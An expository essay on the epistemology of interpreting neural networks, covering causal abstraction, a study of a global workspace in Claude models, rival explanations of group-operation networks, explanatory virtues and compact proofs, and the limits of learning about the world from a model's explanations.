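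One reply is to allow only linear mappings, like the one in the adding example. In the largest model, the scores of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. This makes linear mappings much more informative, but relying on them means assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they can't formally justify this preference. They also found that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear mapping may learn part of the task.

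Testing the mapping on new material also helps. The flexible mapping did badly when the test sentences used names missing from its training data. This kind of test seems the better reply, because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the network stores information. Running the same search on a network with random weights is another sensible check, for the same reason that randomising weights is a good check on saliency maps.

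The objection weakens an argument that Ayonrinde and Jaburi make for mechanistic explanations in general. They reason that if an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations behave as representations when someone intervenes on them, it would almost be a miracle if the explanation were far from the truth. That inference is fair if the explanation could easily have failed, but its success isn't surprising when the mapping is so flexible that it could hardly have failed.

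### Is there a workspace inside Claude?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make a much more ambitious claim than one about a circuit for a single task. They argue that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report on, reason with and use for many purposes, while most of their processing happens elsewhere. Some neuroscientists think a "global workspace" plays this role in the human brain and makes information consciously available. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

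They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would change the final layer, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

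As Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this sort, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time.

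The experiments are about the network itself and could have failed, so they meet two of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirements. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent together, as it should, but only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps of number words failed especially often. Either the models handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens doesn't find the right directions for them.

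The part of the claim that says the workspace matters for flexible thinking but not for automatic processing is harder to test. Removing the strongest J-space directions ruined multi-step reasoning but left the model able to classify text, as the claim predicts. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts as something that doesn't involve the J-space, but removing those directions also reduced the model's scores on trivia questions and translation to well below those of a smaller Claude model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic processing doesn't need the J-space.

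It is less certain that the J-space is a real part of the network. The lens selects directions by their effect on what a model writes, so pushing along them would be expected to change what the model reports. The reasoning results are better evidence, since the "ant" direction made the model write "6", not "ant". To check that the lens directions for intermediate concepts didn't already include the answer, the researchers also swapped the answers' own directions. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network. In another test, they represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split that representation in two. The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the predicted one in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the rest.

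The triviality objection is weaker here than usual, because the researchers calculated the directions from general text instead of fitting them to the answers they hoped to see. Makelov and colleagues' worry still applies, because a direction that could change what a model writes isn't necessarily one the model normally uses to carry information. In the toy network above, the direction with the most effect on the output is (0, 2, 1), but four-fifths of the effect of a swap along it would go through unit 2, which the network never uses.

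The explanation also has gaps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of its ranking in that order through successive layers. This shows the order of the steps but not which components turn 21 into 42. The J-space also accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, so it matches them poorly layer by layer, yet it predicts the results of many interventions. That is a good reason to prefer causal abstraction's test to the layer-by-layer definition of explanatory faithfulness, provided that researchers restrict the mapping.

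Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its report. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The exchange may well have improved the report, but it makes their commentary less independent than a review of a finished report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is useful because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights. It concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

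### Can people understand what networks learn?

Every lens reading is a list of tokens, most of them words that people already know, but networks may also use concepts with no human equivalent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish those that people could learn with a good enough explanation from "alien concepts", which people could never understand. In the strong form of their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class of complexity. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form and leave it to others to define the class.

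There are some reasons for optimism that people can understand how networks work. A network can succeed on new data only by exploiting regularities, and anything regular has a description shorter than the full data. Some networks have learned tidy algorithms, for example for arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Several hypotheses predict that networks come to share the same concepts as they become better predictors. If people use these concepts too, networks will become easier to understand as they improve. People can also extend their memory and attention with notes and computers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to how one general-purpose computer can simulate any other.

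None of these reasons is conclusive. A compressed file is shorter than the original but harder to read, so a short description may still be incomprehensible. Someone with enough paper and time could simulate a network by hand and end up with only the trace that Ayonrinde and Jaburi rightly call unilluminating. Networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on many unreliable shortcuts, and such behaviour may have no concise explanation. The successes so far are weak evidence because researchers tend to choose tasks they already understand. A tool that describes activations in existing words can't reveal a concept that has no word, so its readable output doesn't show that the rest of the network is understandable.

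Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. That is true of explaining whole networks, but much smaller projects could still succeed. For example, to find out how an applicant's postcode led to a refusal, researchers need to understand only the parts of the network that carry the postcode's influence.

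## Choosing between rival explanations

Two teams of researchers studied the same type of small network and described two different mechanisms. The network receives two rearrangements of five cards in a row and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a collection of rearrangements like this a group, because any two combine into another and every one can be undone.

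Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers that moves points in space), multiply the two matrices, and convert the result back into a rearrangement. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that the networks rely on cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements, such as the 24 that move the first card to third place.

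Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, went back to these networks and found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices move a small set of points onto one another. For five cards there are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the cards shuffles the points in the same way. The network scores each candidate answer *z* for the rearrangements *x* and *y* by adding up terms of roughly this form:

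score(*z*) = −Σ *b*ᵀ *ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹) *b*′ × max(0, *a*ᵀ(*b* − *b*′))

Here *ρ* turns a rearrangement into its matrix, *x*⁻¹ undoes *x*, *a* is a fixed vector, and the sum runs over all pairs of points *b* and *b*′. With only two cards, each matrix and vector is a single number. "Leave" has the matrix 1, "swap" has the matrix −1, the points are 1 and −1, and we can set *a* to 1. Only the pair *b* = 1, *b*′ = −1 contributes, and the score is 2 × *ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹). If *x* and *y* are both swaps, "leave" scores 2 and "swap" scores −2. The network outputs "leave", which is correct because two swaps cancel out.

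This account explains why each team had found something real. A unit's response to *x* is *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*a*, which depends only on where undoing *x* moves the point *b*. Since *b* can end up in five places, the 120 rearrangements fall into five sets of 24, called cosets, and the unit responds identically to every rearrangement in a set. The two original accounts conflict if each is meant to describe the whole mechanism, but much less if each describes part of it.

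### One network, many explanations

More careful work settled much of that dispute, but it might not settle others. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a mechanism would pick out a single explanation even if researchers applied them perfectly. They used networks small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes".

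They used both of researchers' search methods. They first looked for circuits and found many that reproduced the network's outputs without error. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations. Then they started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, and both matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

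A smaller XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its inputs *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1. Its two units compute *u*₁ = *p* + *q* and *u*₂ = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1), and its output is *u*₁ − 2*u*₂.

| Inputs | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We could read *u*₁ as "at least one" (true whenever it is above 0), *u*₂ as "both", and the output as "at least one but not both". We could also read *u*₁ as "exactly one" (true when it is 1, false when it is 0 or 2), which would make the output "exactly one but not both". Both readings fit every row.

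An intervention separates the two readings. If one input is 1 and we set *u*₁ to 2, the first reading predicts that the output will still be "yes" and the second predicts "no". The network outputs 2, which is closer to "yes". But the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tried had both passed tests of this kind, so interventions don't always rule out all but one explanation.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network can contain a working part and a spare, as GPT-2 small does with its name-copying heads. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so few tests are available to rule out a wrong explanation. A language model allows far more tests, but also far more candidate explanations.

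Méloux and colleagues say researchers could respond by accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it, by adopting stricter criteria, or by requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The first response can't satisfy people who want to know how the network actually works, and the other two leave open which further criteria to use.

### The likeliest and the loveliest explanation

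Scientists in every field have to choose between rival explanations, because their evidence never rules out all the alternatives. Peter Lipton argues in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000) that they infer the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. But they choose only among competing explanations, and they accept the best one only if it is good enough.

The "best" explanation could mean the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a power to do so is very likely to be right, but it isn't at all lovely. Peter Lipton chooses loveliness. He accepts that scientists infer the explanation they judge likeliest, but saying so doesn't tell us how they do it, just as saying that great chefs cook the tastiest meals doesn't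 tell us how they cook them. He claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

Lipton illustrates this with Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who noticed that childbed fever mostly struck women in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. Bad air over the whole district couldn't explain that difference. Semmelweis also considered whether the cause was a priest who walked through the affected ward ringing a bell, but keeping the priest away changed nothing, as Aizawa (2025) recounts in *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*. Medical students, however, came straight from autopsies to examine women in that ward only. Once they disinfected their hands, the fever declined there. The hypothesis that the students were infecting the women was lovely because it explained both the difference between the wards and the decline after disinfection, and this was also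 the reason to believe it.

Peter Lipton answers a possible objection that Semmelweis simply used Mill's method of comparing cases, and that loveliness played no part in his reasoning. He replies that his own model covers more inferences than its rivals do. Also, if the loveliest hypotheses are usually the ones that scientists judge most likely, this needs explaining, and Lipton's model explains it. These replies support his description of how scientists reason, but they don't show that scientists who reason this way usually reach the truth.

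### Is loveliness a guide to truth?

Loveliness may be subjective. An algebraist might gain more understanding from matrices than from batches of rearrangements, while a card player might prefer the batches. Peter Lipton's account of contrast partly addresses this worry. People's interests determine which question they ask, but not which cause made the difference. Semmelweis chose to compare the two wards, but his interests didn't affect which ward the students visited. The account helps less with virtues such as simplicity. Lipton admits that nobody has an uncontroversial analysis of simplicity, and that the same hypothesis might count as simple in one wording and complex in another.

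*Why it doesn't matter whether the virtues are truth-conducive* distinguishes two assumptions behind inference to the best explanation, both of which philosophers have criticized. The first is that one of the available hypotheses is probably true, and the second is that the most virtuous of them is the most likely to be true.

They challenge the second by asking why the world should be lovely, since the explanation that would give us the deepest understanding might be false. Peter Lipton replies with David Hume's argument that nobody can justify any method of learning from experience without assuming what they set out to prove. If Hume was right, the success of every other method would be just as mysterious. This reply answers someone who doubts all such reasoning, but it doesn't help a researcher who trusts experiments and wants to know whether the simpler of two circuits is more likely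 to be the real one.

Bas van Fraassen attacked the first assumption in 1989. Even if scientists rank their hypotheses perfectly, the best one may be the best of a bad lot, and the true hypothesis may be one that nobody has considered. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, gives the example of a man who hears scratching in the wall and finds that his cheese has gone. He considers an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, but he has not considered that mice might have taken the cheese.

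Peter Lipton replied that we can always compare a hypothesis with its own denial, so that the lot is sure to contain a true hypothesis. Dellsén objects that a denial usually explains nothing. "Nobody broke in" doesn't explain a broken lock and missing valuables, so any hypothesis that explained them at all would beat its denial. Even the living-cheese hypothesis would beat its denial in the same way. Lipton also suggested reaching the verdict indirectly, through a third hypothesis, but Dellsén shows that this still requires comparing an explanation with a mere denial.

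The second reply is that scientists couldn't rank hypotheses reliably unless their background theories were roughly true. Those theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, so scientists must be good at proposing true theories. Dellsén finds "reliably" ambiguous. If it means ranking hypotheses as the evidence warrants, scientists can do that with false background theories. If it means ranking them by how close they are to the truth, scientists can fail because their evidence is misleading. For example, until the 1950s or 1960s, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over drifting ones.

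Dellsén's criticisms seem right, but they don't rule out a more careful form of the inference. The man would not have inferred a prank if he had applied Peter Lipton's own condition that the best explanation must be good enough. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, similarly argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the inference.

The objection still matters in practice for anyone who studies networks. In early 2024, a reader choosing between the matrix and coset explanations of the group networks would have been choosing between two incomplete accounts, because nobody had yet proposed the third. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers who start from candidate algorithms have no systematic way of deciding which ones to try. They usually come up with a few by hand.

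### A list of virtues with formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute over group networks to argue that the study of mechanisms needs explicit criteria for choosing between theories. They collect explanatory virtues from several philosophical traditions and give most of them a formula. Let *E* be an explanation and *x* the data it has to explain, made up of single observations *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. With logarithms to base 2, the results are in bits. The main definitions are:

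- *Accuracy* is P(*x* | *E*), the probability of the data if the explanation is true.
- *Co-explanation* is log P(*x* | *E*) − Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *E*), the amount by which the explanation accounts for the observations together better than one at a time.
- *Unification* is the average co-explanation over the data that might occur, rather than the data that did.
- *Simplicity* has three measures: the number of things the explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.
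- *Hard to vary* describes an explanation for which no small edit would increase log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures complexity.

They add fruitfulness, which is accuracy on data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation, and lawfulness, which is appeal to general principles. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria.

The idea that a good explanation is hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter makes predictions, but we could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing them. We can't so easily replace the tilt of the earth's axis in the scientific explanation, which correctly predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere.

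### Two examples in bits

Suppose a bank's network reads eight yes-or-no entries on a form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible forms. One explanation is a lookup table that gives the network's output for every form. The table takes 256 bits and is never wrong, so its log accuracy is 0.

A rival explanation is the rule "refuse if there are missed payments and no guarantor". Naming one entry out of eight takes 3 bits, so two take 6. Two more bits say whether each entry should be "yes" or "no", and another 2 choose "and" from four possible connecting words, for a total of 10. Suppose the rule is right about 252 forms and wrong about 4. If we state it as certain, the actual data have a probability of zero, so we should spend, say, another 8 bits on giving its error rate. Its log accuracy is then

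252 × log(252/256) + 4 × log(4/256) ≈ −5.7 − 24 = −29.7

We could also patch the rule by naming one of the exceptions, which costs 8 bits.

| Explanation | Length in bits | Log accuracy | Log accuracy minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 256 | 0 | −256 |
| Rule with error rate | 18 | −29.7 | −47.7 |
| Rule with one exception listed | 26 | −23.5 | −49.5 |

The rule easily beats the table. The patch improves the fit by 6.2 bits but takes 8 bits to state, so it isn't worth adding. Saving a theory by listing exceptions has the same flaw, because the exceptions add more to the theory's length than they gain in fit.

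Strangely, the lookup table counts as hard to vary under this definition, because no small edit improves its score. If we change one entry, the table assigns zero probability to the true outcome and its log accuracy falls to minus infinity. Leaving out an entry saves at most one bit and loses one bit of accuracy. The Demeter myth also counts as hard to vary, because swapping one goddess for another leaves its score unchanged. We could require every edit to make the score worse, but then "no guarantor and missed payments", which only reorders the rule, would count against the rule. Comparing total scores is more useful than testing small edits.

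To illustrate co-explanation, suppose a language model translates ten sentences into French and German. Each contains the word "bat", with nothing to show whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. For every sentence, the French and German translations use the same sense. One explanation is that a shared part of the network determines the sense for both languages. Another is that each language has its own part, which determines the sense independently of the other. Under both explanations, the two senses are equally likely.

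The log probabilities of the 20 individual choices add up to −20 under either explanation. If a shared part makes the choice, the log probability of all 20 together is −10, because the German sense is certain once we know the French one. The shared explanation therefore has 10 bits of co-explanation and the other has none, so the data are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable under the shared explanation.

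Unification differs from co-explanation if the explanation allows exceptions. Suppose the explanation is that the languages agree in 90 per cent of sentences. Ten matches then give about 8.5 bits of co-explanation, but unification is only about 5.3 bits, because it averages in the mismatches expected under the explanation.

Co-explanation is, by definition, one of the two parts that make up log accuracy, so adding it to the score as a further reason to believe the shared explanation would count the same evidence twice. It can also favour bad explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo's observation that conspiracy theories are unusually good at tying scattered facts together. These theories need a great deal of complexity to do so, which is why the score has to include length.

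### How the methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these virtues to rate four methods. One of these, clustering, sorts a network's inputs or activations into groups and treats everything in a group alike. Their main judgements are:

| Method | Credited with | Faulted for |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Testable predictions, adjustable simplicity | Gives no causal mechanism, often inaccurate |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable predictions, one dictionary of features for many activations | Researchers can add features without a clear reason |
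| Circuits | A causal mechanism, testable predictions | Little attention to links between circuits or to general laws |
| Compact proofs | Rewarding accuracy and simplicity together | Only partial use of general laws, no known way to apply them to much larger models |

The ratings describe how much each method rewards a virtue, so a method can rate well for accuracy and still produce inaccurate explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who assigned the ratings, are not independent. Jaburi helped write Wu and colleagues' paper, which uses compact proofs, and Ayonrinde helped develop a version of sparse autoencoders that the paper containing the ratings presents as a useful case study. They publish their rubric, so other people can repeat the exercise, but its categories require a lot of judgement. For instance, a method gets partial credit for unification if it "has the potential" to recognise some.

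### Compact proofs

A compact proof turns an explanation into a guarantee about the network. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the percentage of questions the network answers correctly. This minimum has to hold even if the explanation is false, because otherwise anyone could get a minimum of 100% by writing that the network is always right.

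Two verifiers need no explanation of the network. One always returns zero, a lower bound on accuracy that is true of every network and requires no computation, but is useless. The other runs the network on every question. Its answer is exact, but for five cards it has to compute 14,400 × 120 = 1,728,000 scores, and for a language model it would never finish. A good explanation should allow a guarantee close to the true accuracy (a tight one) from a much shorter calculation (a compact one). These aims conflict because a verifier that checks fewer details has to allow for larger possible errors.

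Wu and colleagues build their verifier in three steps:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealised network.
2. Find by how much the right answer beats its closest rival in that network.
3. Work out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 9 and the best wrong answer 5. If the real network's scores are all within 1.5 of the idealised ones, the right answer gets at least 7.5 and the best wrong answer at most 6.5, so the real network must be right. If the scores could differ by 2.5, the ranges overlap and the verifier can't count the question as correct, even though the real network may well answer it correctly.

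The explanation saves work in the second step. In the idealised network, scores depend only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, so the right answer outscores the next best by the same margin on all 14,400 questions, and 120 scores are enough to calculate that margin. The whole check ran three times as fast as trying every question, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the five-card networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

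This is good evidence that the new explanation captures more of what these networks do. It is weaker evidence against the older explanations, because Wu and colleagues had to turn those into verifiers themselves, and someone else might have done it better. For the other 55 per cent of networks, the low guarantees could mean that the explanation fits badly or that the third step allowed for errors that never occur. A proof also certifies only how often the network is right, so the method couldn't distinguish between two different mechanisms that led to equally short and tight proofs.

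### What the virtues assume

This framework relies heavily on simplicity, which depends on the language used to write the explanation. For example, one algorithm for XOR is "(*p* or *q*) and not (*p* and *q*)", and another is "(*p* and not *q*) or (*q* and not *p*)". If the available operations are "and", "or" and "not", the first algorithm is simpler because it takes four operations and the second takes five. Replacing "and" with the single operation "this but not that" makes the second simpler, without any change to the network. The second then takes only three operations, while the first still takes four because "*p* and *q*" must be written as "*p* but not (not *q*)".

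Measuring the length of the shortest possible program helps only partly. Switching programming languages changes that length by at most the size of a translator between them, which hardly matters if two explanations differ by millions of bits. But a translator may take hundreds of bits, and the two accounts of XOR differ by only a few. Also, no general procedure can find the shortest program.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for networks is an open question, but the choice has practical effects. With sparse autoencoders, measuring simplicity by the number of bits in a description instead of the number of active features helped researchers avoid splitting features needlessly and gave them a principled way to choose the dictionary size.

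They also assume that the virtues indicate truth. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably does so, and say they hope readers will agree that the properties on their list qualify. This is easy to accept for accuracy and success on new data, but much less obvious for simplicity. If training tends to favour simple solutions, simpler accounts of networks would be more likely to be true at the outset, but a simple account of a network that had memorised its answers would be false.

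Aizawa raises a different doubt about Peter Lipton's list, which includes mechanism, precision, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness and fit with background beliefs. Scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, as Lipton develops them, belong to general hypotheses that explain many things, so they can't help a scientist interpret one experimental result. Scientists also don't always insist on a mechanism. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that an electrode touching the wall of a nerve fibre had damaged it, without being able to say how. Similarly, an explanation of why a bank's network refused one applicant can be precise and accurate, but only a general claim about the network could have much scope.

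Researchers could test whether simpler explanations of networks tend to be true, though not whether the whole world is lovely. They could take networks trained to match a known causal model, collect rival explanations that fit each network's behaviour equally well, and count how often the simplest one is correct. The result might differ between small networks trained on algebra and large ones trained on text.

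## From explaining a model to explaining the world

A loan applicant may learn nothing about why borrowers fail to repay, even from a correct account of the bank's network. Scientists face the same problem when they train a network to predict a disease and hope to learn how the disease works from an explanation of the network's predictions. Anyone who read the pneumonia model this way would have concluded that asthma protects pneumonia patients.

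### Is opacity the obstacle?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that when people learn little about a subject from an accurate network, the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models. People often blame the network's opacity instead.

She begins with a fully transparent model. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. The board ended up segregated, although every coin would have stayed put with only 30 per cent of its neighbours like itself. This is a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that individual preferences alone could segregate a city. A how-actually explanation would have to show that such preferences do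 drive people's moves in real cities, which studying the checkerboard cannot do. About twenty years later, researchers found limited evidence that they do.

Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. Deep Patient, trained on the records of over 700,000 patients, predicted 78 medical problems and improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. It had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so we learn little about a patient from knowing they were tested. That suggests the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, so we can't assume it has found the causes of disease.

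Another network tells melanomas from healthy moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so they can use the network to help explain why a mole needs a biopsy. The last network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Shown five pictures of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it told them apart 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. The three networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that people can learn more from some than from others because the evidence differs.

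Räz and Beisbart accept that the evidence matters, but they point out that a comparison between equally opaque networks can't show that opacity is harmless. They also reject one of Sullivan's analogies, in which a climate scientist uses a program that computes factorials without knowing how it does so. The scientist knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a comparably short description of what a deep network computes. Deep Patient can predict schizophrenia from medical records, but this doesn't identify even a possible cause. On their view, scientists can get a weak kind of understanding from opaque networks, such as knowledge of correlations, but not an explanation of why things happen.

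Their best argument is that the two obstacles are hard to separate. To find out whether a network relies on a real cause of disease, we need to know what it relies on. Sullivan seems to accept part of this. She wants saliency maps to expose networks that recognise wolves by the snow behind them, and in a later restatement Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on do matter, though its inner details don't. What remains in dispute is how much people must know about a network, and whether current methods can tell them. (Others question her comparison with toy models like Schelling's. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without claiming to capture what produces them.)

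### Two checks that leave something out

Suppose that researchers do find out exactly what an accurate network relies on. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this still wouldn't tell them how the phenomenon works. Let *f* be the way the phenomenon turns inputs into outcomes, *h* the model that scientists train to imitate it, and *g* an explanation they extract from *h*. The argument goes:

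1. Reliability compares the predictions of *h* with the outcomes of *f*.
2. Faithfulness compares *g* with *h*.
3. To conclude from *g* how the phenomenon works, scientists need to know that *h* works in the same way as *f*, and not only that the outcomes match.
4. Neither reliability nor faithfulness compares the workings of *h* with those of *f*.
5. So no combination of the two can justify the conclusion, however well the model and the explanation score.

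A made-up factory shows the problem. A solvent makes workers cough, and everyone who handles it wears blue overalls, while nobody else does. Let *S* be 1 for workers who handle the solvent and 0 for the rest, and let *B* be 1 for blue overalls and 0 for white. Someone fits this model to the records of 1,000 workers, where 1 means a cough:

cough = *w* × *S* + (1 − *w*) × *B*

Since *S* and *B* are always equal in the records, the model fits perfectly for any value of *w*. Training might end at *w* = 1, where the model uses only the solvent, or at *w* = 0, where it uses only the overalls.

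| Worker | Number in the records | What happens | Prediction if *w* = 1 | Prediction if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, blue overalls | 300 | Cough | Cough | Cough |
| No solvent, white overalls | 700 | No cough | No cough | No cough |
| Solvent, white overalls | 0 | Cough | Cough | No cough |
| No solvent, blue overalls | 0 | No cough | No cough | Cough |

If training ends at *w* = 0, a faithful explanation gives all the importance to the overalls. We can confirm this by changing *B* and rerunning the model, which flips the prediction. The explanation is right about the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that blue overalls make people cough. More records from factories with the same dress code wouldn't reveal the mistake. The employer would have to dress at least one worker who handles the solvent in white overalls. That would be an intervention on the factory, whereas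 the test of faithfulness intervened only on the model.

Real networks have made this kind of error. Oh and Jin discuss a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training, but saliency maps highlighted the markers that distinguish a patient's left side from the right, as well as signs of disease. To check the maps, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks relied on the markers. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer matched the diagnosis in this way, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps alone couldn't have shown that the markers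 were irrelevant to the disease. People knew that from how radiologists read X-rays and where the images came from, and the drop in performance at new hospitals was independent evidence that the shortcut was specific to the original sources.

Testing a network at new hospitals reveals that it relies on a misleading clue only if the clue fails there. In the same study, some differences in how patients were positioned for the X-ray were related to the diagnosis in the same way in both datasets. To expose a network that relied on positioning, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could edit an image to add signs of disease, or look for a ward that positions everyone alike. Either approach requires knowledge of diseases and hospitals that they couldn't get from the network's accuracy or from a faithful explanation of the network.

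### Why perfect accuracy isn't enough

The overalls model would fail as soon as someone changed the dress code. More surprisingly, Oh and Jin claim that the gap remains even if a model is right about every possible input and its explanation is perfectly faithful.

Suppose three rivers carry amounts of water *x*, *y* and *z* towards a lake. The first two join upstream and the third reaches the lake separately, so the lake receives (*x* + *y*) + *z*. A neural network could predict the total perfectly by calculating *x* + (*y* + *z*). A faithful explanation of the network would describe it as adding *y* and *z* first, even though the second and third rivers don't meet before the lake.

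Another network might happen to add *x* and *y* first. A scientist who read a faithful explanation of that network as a description of the rivers would be right, but only by luck. With the previous network, accuracy and faithfulness would also have been perfect, but her belief would have been false. Oh and Jin conclude that accuracy and faithfulness can't be what justifies her belief, even when it is true.

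An engineer could avoid the problem by building the network so that it has to add *x* and *y* first. Oh and Jin reply that the engineer would only know to do this from a map of the rivers, so the missing evidence would still come from outside the network. The constraint would also leave the finer details open, because even if the network has to add the right pair of numbers, the way it adds them needn't resemble water flowing together.

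The argument is convincing about mechanisms, but Oh and Jin apply it to the whole "causal, mechanistic, or counterfactual organisation" of a phenomenon, which seems too broad. If a network is right for every combination of flows, including those someone brings about on purpose, it correctly predicts how the lake would change if one river carried more water. On Woodward's account, that is already explanatory. But the network can't predict the effect of blocking the channel below the point where *x* and *y* join. The lake would then receive only *z*, whereas removing the network's first step, which adds *y* and *z*, would leave *x*. So when a network is perfectly accurate, the gap between explaining it and explaining the world is limited to what happens between the inputs and the outcome. The gap is much wider in practice, because scientists rarely test a model against interventions on every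 input, and in ordinary records a cause may never vary separately from whatever accompanies it.

### What someone can still conclude

Durán defends a reliabilist view, on which a model's good record of being right can justify people in believing its output. As Oh and Jin present the objection, some knowledge requires only that the model track the phenomenon, not that it work the same way. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. The factory's nurse can use the overalls model to decide how much cough medicine to order without knowing why it works. But if the manager bans blue overalls to stop the coughing, the coughing will continue, because he has mistaken a reliable sign for a cause. The model's record gave him no reason to think the overalls caused the coughing.

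Oh and Jin use Sullivan's distinction to argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can contribute to a how-possibly claim (a hypothesis worth investigating), but can't by itself support a how-actually claim, such as that overalls cause the cough. It can contribute to a how-possibly claim if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from similar systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested against the phenomenon. The last condition is very easy to meet, since even the hypothesis about overalls is testable. So most explanations would probably qualify, and scientists would still need background knowledge to decide which ones are worth testing.

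### Learning from the learners

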